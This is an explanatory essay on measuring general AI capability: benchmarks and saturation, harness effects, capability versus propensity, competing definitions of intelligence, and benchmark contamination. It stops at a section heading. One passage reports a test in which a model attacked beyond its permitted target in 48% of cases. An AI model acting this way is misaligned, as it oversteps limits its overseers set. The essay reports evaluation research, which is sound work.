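# Measuring the growth of general AI capability and anticipating abilities nobody planned

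## What a general capability measure is for

A general capability measure is a number, or a position on a scale, that summarises how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do across many kinds of task. Developers, governments and independent researchers use these measures to compare systems, judge how fast successive systems improve, and decide when a new one needs precautions. The measures are needed because developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, discover much of what a model can do only after building it.

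### Where the abilities come from

A general-purpose model handles a wide range of tasks, such as translation, tax questions and programming, without anyone writing a separate program for each. Most earlier AI systems did one job. An evaluator of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only had to test its chess. A general-purpose model has more tasks to check, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) points out that users can also combine them as they please, for example by asking for the solution to an equation in Latin verse. Tasks then vary along many dimensions at once, and the number of test cases needed to cover them evenly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten settings per dimension, three dimensions require a thousand test cases and ten dimensions require ten billion.

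Such a model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. During pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text uses about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) that OpenAI pre-trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics processors. Training compute depends on the number of chips,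 how fast they are and how long they run.

Later stages of training, known as post-training, turn the text predictor into something useful. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or let it attempt problems and reinforce whatever led to success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, says that improvements increasingly come from post-training (extract reproduced by barnoldlaw, 2026, in *AI Safety*). Training compute therefore gives only a rough idea of what a finished model can do.

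Developers don't build a general-purpose model from a list of abilities. They aim for some skills, especially programming, by choosing data and rewards, but the model also learns many others. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the difficulty as a missing specification. An engineer can check a payroll program against a document that states what it must do, but a general-purpose model has no such document and no single task on which to maximise its performance. According to the safety report quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, even developers often find it hard to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities. Developers therefore test models to find out what they can do.

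### Benchmarks, scores and saturation

Evaluators usually test and compare systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The model may reason at length and run code, and must then submit a short program that returns its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong or missing answer earns none, and the score is the percentage of problems solved.

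A score on a few dozen problems is a noisy estimate of how the system would do on all problems of that kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 19% (±6%) on 48 problems. That margin matches one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of problems. A 95% confidence interval, a range built so that 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true rate, is about twice as wide and runs from roughly 8% to 30%. Repeat runs also show this noise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

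A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4 reached that point fourteen months after its launch, as the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) recounts in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI built the first FrontierMath problems in 2024 because older mathematics tests barely separated the leading models. When models began to solve those problems too, it added Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the new problems, mostly by doing a few weeks of research each and turning the result into a question a computer can mark. At the launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, all models together had solved three problems, and Epoch AI wrote on its page that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no AI had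 yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores are not strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Some months earlier, it had raised the amount of text a model could use per problem tenfold. The corrections alone cannot explain the rise. Even if a model at launch had solved all 12 of the problems that later needed correcting and been wrongly marked as failing them, adding the three that some model did solve would bring the total to 15 of 43, about 35%. The effect of the larger text allowance is harder to bound in this way.

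OpenAI's results on FrontierMath also involve a conflict of interest, because the company paid for the benchmark's development and can see some of the problems. If that access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on those problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, did worse on them, scoring 25% on the 28 problems open to OpenAI and 55% on the 20 that Epoch AI holds back. With so few problems, the 30-point gap was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the access did not help.

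The score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 out of 41 problems, because two of the 43 are public and left out of the scoring. A better system can gain only one more problem. Burden notes that two systems that both score 99% on a test may differ in capability if the test discriminates poorly among high performers. A saturated test also doesn't show how much of the subject lies beyond it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that mathematicians had not settled, with a budget of $300 per problem and a requirement that the software Lean check each proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

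### Capability, propensity and the system around the model

A system's capability is what it can do when set up to do its best, and its propensity is what it tends to do. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* gives the ability to offer useful instructions for building weapons as an example of a capability, and a habit of rating job applicants differently by gender as one of a propensity.

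Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models a difficult or impossible hacking task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A capability measure should reflect only the first change. A few repeatable successes prove that a model has an ability, but a clean record proves that it lacks a tendency only in the situations tested, which in this case OpenAI designed itself.

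The word "system" also needs care. A model on its own takes in text or images and produces text, but people mostly use it inside a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The benchmark score belongs to the combination. The harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a Standard harness, in which it carries forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was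 set to none, well above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

The widely reported comparison was 99.9% for the new model against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that it printed these figures without a caveat. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, the new model scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score came from the set-up, since the same model scored three times as high once its harness retained past reasoning and condensed long sessions.

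### Three decisions and what they require

Burden argues that people test a system to predict how it will perform later on tasks outside the test. What they need from the score depends on the decision they have to make.

A buyer choosing between two systems, or a government asking who leads, needs only a ranking. Any scale that places the more capable system higher will do, even if its steps are uneven. But general capability may not have a single ranking. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale that Epoch AI fits to scores from dozens of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the version of the index for software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. The overall ranking depends on how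 much weight each field carries, so the software engineering ranking is more useful to a buyer who wants a system for programming.

Judging the pace of progress requires more than a ranking of systems. To say that systems improved faster this year than last, one has to compare the sizes of two gains, which makes sense only if a unit means the same amount everywhere on the scale. Benchmark percentages do not have this property. Suppose three successive systems score 50%, 90% and 98%. In percentage points, the gains are 40 and then 8, a sharp slowdown. But the error rate falls from 50% to 10% to 2%, a fivefold cut each time, with no slowdown. Both readings give the same ranking, and there is no way to tell from the scores alone which is right. The ECI is one attempt at better units. Another is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system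 completes with a stated probability.

A capability measure can also be used to decide when precautions are due. A developer or regulator may set a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stated precautions, and then assess whether a system has reached it, without comparing it to others. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and released a version that refuses requests to write exploits for vulnerabilities. For this purpose, the scale can be uneven elsewhere as long as the measurement is accurate near the threshold.

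That proviso is demanding, because a poor harness that took ten points off every system would preserve the ranking and the estimate of growth but make every system look safer than it is. If a regulator had required precautions from any system above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have fallen well short of that threshold in the Standard harness and exceeded it by almost 20 points in the other. Chan observes that underestimating a model's capabilities may do more harm than overestimating them when deciding whether to release it, but warns that a regulator who penalises only underestimates would give developers a reason to exaggerate.

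### Abilities nobody planned

All three decisions rest on tests that somebody thought to write. An unforeseen capability is one that developers neither deliberately trained for nor expected. AI's success on FrontierMath Tier 4 surprised people who had expected some problems to remain unsolved by AI for decades, but it was a failed forecast rather than an unforeseen capability, because developers deliberately pursue mathematical skill.

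Unforeseen capabilities can arise in at least three ways. Some may be absent in one model and present in the next. Others grow steadily over several generations of models but look sudden because nobody tested for them earlier. Still others are already present in a released model, but nobody has yet found the instructions that bring them out. For example, researchers discovered chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, after OpenAI had released GPT-3. Chan cites the significant and unexpected gains this brought on numerous tasks.

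An evaluator who has only the first surprising result cannot tell these cases apart. To find out, the evaluator has to run the new test on older models in the same harness. Scores of 10%, 30% and 55% over three generations would show steady growth that had gone unobserved, while scores of 0%, 0% and 55% would suggest a jump. Something like this retest happened by accident after OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an observer, Ryan Fedasiuk, who reported that two older models had since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. The evidence is second-hand, and a problem may be easier once the answer is known to exist, but the report suggests that older models had part of the ability before anyone tested them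 for it.

If an ability grows steadily, a test written early enough would show the trend in advance. If the ability appears suddenly, earlier scores contain no trend to extend, and people may first notice it when it is fully developed in a model they already use.

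## Defining general capability

To measure how capable a system is, an evaluator must first define general capability. Published definitions are based on reward earned across all possible environments, speed of learning, a range of human mental abilities, or work that people pay for. The ranking of two systems can reverse when the evaluator switches definitions, and sometimes when the evaluator only changes a setting within one definition.

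### Performance across all possible environments

The most general definition is a mathematical one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E

The agent, π, is anything that takes in the history so far and chooses the next action, whether a program or a person pushing buttons. The environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads two fair coins will show.

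V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The total reward in any environment is capped at 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the coin game gives a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5.

The set E contains every environment that respects this limit and whose probabilities a computer can calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. The weight of an environment μ depends on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and halves with every extra bit. The program is written for a fixed computer called the reference machine.

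Legg and Hutter justify the weights in the sum with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but continues with 58. 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test because the rule behind it is simpler, and the weights likewise favour agents that assume simple rules.

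The definition has several advantages. It applies to any agent without assuming human senses or a human education, and an agent's score doesn't depend on how other agents perform. It also separates general systems from narrow ones. The chess computer Deep Blue would have a high V in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

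Nobody can compute the score, however. Establishing K for an environment requires showing that no shorter program describes it, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter therefore offer a definition rather than a test. They suggest approximating it by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting each result by the program's length. Another option is to replace K with a quantity that is computable because it also counts running time. The C-Test does this with letter puzzles, such as continuing a, d, g, j, but it tests only prediction, not action. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, still described the step from the definition to a practical test as "not straightforward".

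A small example shows a further difficulty. Suppose that only three environments exist, and that two reference machines assign them different program lengths.

| Environment | K and weight, first machine | K and weight, second machine | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (0.125) | 5 (0.03125) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 (0.03125) | 3 (0.125) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10 (0.00098) | 10 (0.00098) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

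On the first machine, A scores 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.03125 + 0.9 × 0.00098, or about 0.120, and B scores about 0.092. On the second machine, A scores about 0.054 and B about 0.129. The agents behave the same on both machines. Only the language of the programs differs, and a two-bit shift in program length is enough to reverse the ranking.

The third environment adds less than 0.001 to either score. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. Much of what people want from AI, such as keeping a company's accounts, would take a far longer program to describe, so success at any one such task would barely change the score.

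Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, equal to the length of a translator between the two machines. Those extra bits don't matter for many purposes, but here they are in an exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that switching machines can change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple machines.

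*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of machine, using a version of the measure that discounts later rewards and admits a slightly wider class of environments. The main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on a given machine. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that never gives any reward if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and gives full reward forever if it starts with any other. They then choose another machine on which the program for this environment is so short that the environment takes, say, 99% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

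The choice of machine can also bring the score of any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. It does this by giving most of the weight to an environment that punishes every departure from that agent's behaviour. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

A defender can answer that nobody would choose such a machine in good faith. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but there is no accepted account of what a natural one would be. The best-known attempt ranked machines by how easily others can simulate them, and it failed because the mathematical problem has no solution. Requiring a short translator to some natural machine still leaves open which machines are natural. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions across many environments,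 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights. An evaluator who adopts universal intelligence still has to choose how much each environment counts, and makes that choice by picking a reference machine.

### Efficiency of learning

Universal intelligence does not depend on how an agent gets its results. An extremely large table of prepared answers would score as well as a clever algorithm. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about how well the machine works.

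In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data.

Imagine three systems that all win 80% of their games at a new card game.

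| System | Wins before practice | Wins after practice | Practice games | Points gained per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 80% | 100 | 0.7 |
| D | 10% | 80% | 10,000 | 0.007 |
| E | 78% | 80% | 10 | 0.2 |

All three systems score the same on a test of skill, but C is a hundred times as efficient as D. System E needed the fewest practice games, but it already knew a near-identical game and had little left to learn. The last column is a simplification, because Chollet also accounts for how much the new task differs from what the system has encountered before. It still shows why he counts prior knowledge as well as practice.

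For a general-purpose model, both quantities are hard to obtain. A model may have trained on ten trillion tokens of text, and an outsider who can't search that text cannot tell whether it contained the rules of the card game or ten thousand discussions of strategy. Inventing a new game avoids part of the problem, but only until the game is published and enters the next model's training data.

Efficiency is also the wrong measure for some decisions. A system that can write working attacks on software is equally dangerous whether its developer needed a thousand examples or a billion to teach it. But efficiency might be a better guide than skill to how a system will handle tasks that nobody has tested, because an efficient learner depends less on having seen something similar in training.

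### Profiles modelled on human psychology

A third approach is to check which human abilities a machine shares, since humans are the one well-studied example of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system with 100 points counts as AGI.

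| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
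| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ten of those points come from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero; the version tested could not perceive images. Dropping those two domains and rescaling the rest gives GPT-4 34% and GPT-5 59%, a gain of 25 points. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth and say that other weightings could be reasonable.

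They also warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90% by getting full marks in every domain except long-term memory storage, where it scores zero, and it would be unable to retain anything new from one day to the next. So they recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores.

The framework specifies tasks and gives examples, but it is not a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so a developer cannot reach 100% just by training on a known set of questions. However, two graders may disagree, and a change in the score between two years may partly reflect different graders or tests.

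In March 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a rival framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Shane Legg, co-author of the 2007 formula, also co-wrote this paper. It lists ten faculties, with no formula or total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

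Their protocol has three stages:

1. The evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay private, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate one ability at a time, and an independent party should audit both tasks and results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and the same access to tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
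3. The evaluators work out, for each faculty, what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The human sample addresses the lack of robust comparisons with people that Burnell and colleagues see in earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Percentiles are also easy to understand, but they need careful interpretation. Burnell and colleagues treat a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the system may outperform different people in each one. If people's abilities in the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would be above the median in all ten; if they were perfectly correlated, half would. The true share lies somewhere between, so scoring above the median in all ten faculties is harder than doing so in any one.

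Percentiles also cannot distinguish between systems that outperform everyone in the sample. If a system beats all thousand people, a successor ten times better gets the same result. In 2007, Legg and Hutter rejected IQ-style scores for machines because such scores place an individual relative to a group, while one machine might outperform another by many orders of magnitude.

The two frameworks treat tools differently. A model without long-term memory can compensate by rereading a very long record of earlier work, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they disguise what a system lacks. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use, though they admit this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed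 a calculator. Testing the whole system is the better way to measure capability, but the distinction Hendrycks and colleagues draw is still useful for predicting where the system will fail. For example, they expect rereading to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

A list of faculties drawn from human psychology can miss abilities that humans lack. Tests of animals have the same problem. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so a tester who thinks visually would underrate them. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that people do not, and present their ten faculties as a starting point.

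So far it is also mostly a plan. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for several faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing tests cover least well: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Until such tests exist, evaluators face a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a puzzle meant to test attention may actually test reading.

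### Performance on paid work

An evaluator can also measure the share of paid work a system can do, instead of its mental abilities. This measure is easy to interpret and close to what a buyer wants to know. Burnell and colleagues consider tests on real workflows essential before anyone deploys a system in a specific setting, and think these tests predict economic effects better than cognitive tests do.

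Revenue is a poor measure of capability. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to ability. When every company offers good machine translation, each earns less from it, even though the systems translate as well as before. An evaluator who defines capability by economic value does better to count tasks completed to a professional standard than revenue.

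### The case for dropping intelligence

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that psychologists, neuroscientists and educators have never agreed on what intelligence is. They also find that a model that scores higher than another on the ARC-AGI puzzles often does not score higher on LMArena, where people judge which model's answers they prefer.

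That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. If two measures disagree, either may be wrong, and people may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well laid out. The conceptual argument is stronger. Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that developers should build all-purpose systems, that some fixed set of tasks represents what matters, and that a single inner trait explains success. They keep only the first. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but Dhar and colleagues reply that tasks with overlapping demands would produce this pattern even without a common trait.

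In place of intelligence, they propose generality, which they define as a system's average performance over tasks drawn from a probability distribution Q. Like universal intelligence, this is a weighted average of performance, but with Q in place of 2^(−K). If all three environments in the earlier example count equally, agent B leads with an average of 0.77 to agent A's 0.67. Someone still has to choose Q, and that choice still determines which agent scores higher, but it is now explicit, so others can dispute it.

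An average score doesn't show whether a system succeeds on easy or hard tasks, so Dhar and colleagues also plot its success rate against task difficulty. Their index of generality is one divided by the spread of the system's successes along the difficulty scale. For example, if tasks are spaced evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10, one system might solve everything up to 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but the first has an index of 0.31 and the second 0.15. The first system's higher index makes sense because users can rely on a system that never fails an easy task.

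In other cases, though, the index would rank the weakest system highest if used alone. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores only 0.11, while one that can do nothing above difficulty 1 scores about 3.5. Evaluators who use the index therefore have to report the level of performance with it.

Dhar and colleagues' argument for testing many tasks also needs a correction. They argue that with n tasks and m questions on each, the error in the estimated average shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mn). But an earlier line of their proof contains an error term that shrinks only with the number of tasks, and they drop it from the final formula without justification. The final formula therefore gives the same error for ten tasks with a thousand questions each as for a thousand tasks with ten questions each, since both total ten thousand questions. If tasks differ much from one another,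 the thousand tasks give a far better estimate of general performance.

Another reply to the whole objection is that a measure can be useful before anyone has settled the concept behind it. Legg and Hutter defend their own formula this way. They argue that a machine with a very high score would perform well in most simple and moderately complex environments, which would be worth knowing whether or not one called it intelligence. They also note that IQ scores predict academic performance even though experts still disagree about what the tests measure.

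This reply works for capability, which requires no inner trait to explain it, but it does not justify treating any particular set of tests as the definition. Legg and Hutter draw a parallel with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. A developer can do much the same with a benchmark by training on questions like those in it. It is safer to define capability more broadly than any test, and to treat each test as a sample that evaluators can replace.

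### Choosing a definition for each decision

A buyer who wants to rank systems should average their performance over the work the buyer needs done, which amounts to choosing Q. A government that asks which country or company leads has no natural list of tasks, so a profile of scores by domain is more useful to it than a total. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains defined by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it ranks at least as high under any weights. When each of two systems leads in some domains, the ranking depends on the weights, and no weights are neutral. Anyone who publishes such a ranking has to state the weights used.

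Measuring the pace of progress requires a scale that stays fixed from year to year and extends above human level. Universal intelligence would meet both requirements, but nobody can compute it. Human percentiles don't extend above human level. Hendrycks and colleagues' total score counts a point for hearing the same as a point for mathematics, though nothing shows that the two represent equal progress. The remaining option is average performance on a broad collection of tasks with a known range of difficulty. Evaluators have to keep the collection fixed while comparing systems, even though Dhar and colleagues rightly doubt that any fixed collection stays representative for long. When the tasks change, evaluators can run older systems on the new tasks to avoid mistaking a change in the test for a change in capability.

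Capability thresholds require a narrower measure. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately from AGI, because either may arrive before AGI. A regulator concerned with pathogens therefore needs to measure that ability and compare the system with specialists. A representative sample of a thousand adults contains hardly any virologists, so a score at its 99th percentile is little evidence of whether a system could help build a virus. Learning speed also matters, because a fast learner that falls just short on a test may cross the threshold later, once a user supplies the missing instructions.

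## Choosing tasks and testing a system at its best

After defining the capability to measure, an evaluator chooses tasks that represent it. The evaluator samples tasks from a stated domain, includes a range of difficulty, keeps the answers private, records how people perform under the same conditions, and checks the scoring. All of this happens before the evaluator runs the system with a stated harness and budget. A mistake at any of these steps can change the score by tens of points without being detectable from the score alone.

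### Sampling tasks and spreading their difficulty

Burden distinguishes a task, such as finding a way through a maze, from its instances, which are individual mazes that differ in width, height and layout. A score is an average over the instances in the test, so choosing the instances again means choosing how much weight each kind gets. The evaluator can copy the mix that users will meet or include more of the instances that matter most.

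Evaluators often take whatever tasks are easy to collect. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of AI programming, has 500 problems, all from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem starts from an issue that someone reported to one of these projects and a programmer later resolved. The system receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden automatic tests then check whether the new code works. A high score is good evidence that a system can repair well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can do software engineering in general.

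Testing systems on a second sample of tasks from the same domain can show that the first sample was narrow or unrepresentative. The best systems had reached 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified by about August 2025. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models started at 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer programming tasks. The newer tasks were meant to be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the older sample was bad, but it does show that neither percentage can be read as the share of programming work that AI could do.

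Evaluators need to choose the difficulty of tasks with the same care. Suppose a system solves every maze up to 20 by 20 squares and none that are larger. It scores 90% on a test where nine in ten mazes are within that limit, and 10% on a test where only one in ten is. The limit is the same on both tests, which is why Burden prefers to report it rather than a percentage. To find the limit, the evaluator needs tasks on both sides of it and a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the system being tested. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

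Keeping only the tasks that current systems fail makes a benchmark last longer, but it also raises the share of faulty tasks, because no system can reliably pass a task whose answer key is wrong.

### Keeping the answers private

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test's tasks or answers, so that the score partly measures recall. SWE-bench Verified was especially vulnerable to this because the projects and their original fixes are public.

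OpenAI noticed the problem in its own models. One set of hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that this parameter had probably entered the software around version 4.1, and added it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

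OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. Each model could reproduce parts of the original fix or the exact problem text for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifier. This kind of probe shows that a model has seen a problem, but it doesn't measure how much that raised the model's score. A model that reproduces nothing may also have learned the idea behind a solution.

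An evaluator can estimate the gain with a held-out set, like the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI. The comparison is fairest when the evaluator chooses the withheld tasks at random. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that, for FrontierMath as a whole, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, 50 of which are held out.

Fifty questions can reveal only a large effect. If a system solves about half the questions in both the group of 250 and the group of 50, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/250 + 0.25/50), or about 8 percentage points. A gap would have to exceed about 15 points to stand out from chance, so a leak that raised the score by five points would go unnoticed.

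Private tasks also become less private with use, because testing a model that runs on its developer's computers means sending the tasks to the developer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a partial remedy for the ARC puzzles. They are split into public, semi-private and fully private sets, and record scores are reported only on the last two.

### Recording human performance

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks, and the comparison fails if the people and the system work under different conditions. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of historical knowledge. If the system can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory, so the people need internet access too.

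Even under equal conditions, "human level" can mean several things. For ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set before ARC-AGI-3, between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved every task in the final set. *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that people can solve all the tasks without training. That is reasonable, but 100% is not an average person's score. If ten people each have a 40% chance of solving a task, at least two of them will succeed about 95% of the time. The typical person could therefore fail most tasks in a set that passes the same check.

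In ARC-AGI-3, for example, two accounts of human performance differ widely. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. These are compatible because the score also depends on how few actions a player needs, and because ARC Prize's statement is about what some people can do. But a system that scores 60% looks far behind people if judged by ARC Prize's statement, and ahead of them if judged by OpenAI's estimate.

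ARC Prize tested about 500 people and set its baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it, so the baseline leaves out players who gave up. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels when it ran with OpenAI's context-management features. In another harness, it could also write and run code, and it built its own maze solvers and planners. The people tested had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result from that harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Readers can spot mismatches like this only if the evaluator publishes the conditions of the human study, including its time limits, pay, tools and dropouts.

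### Checking the scoring

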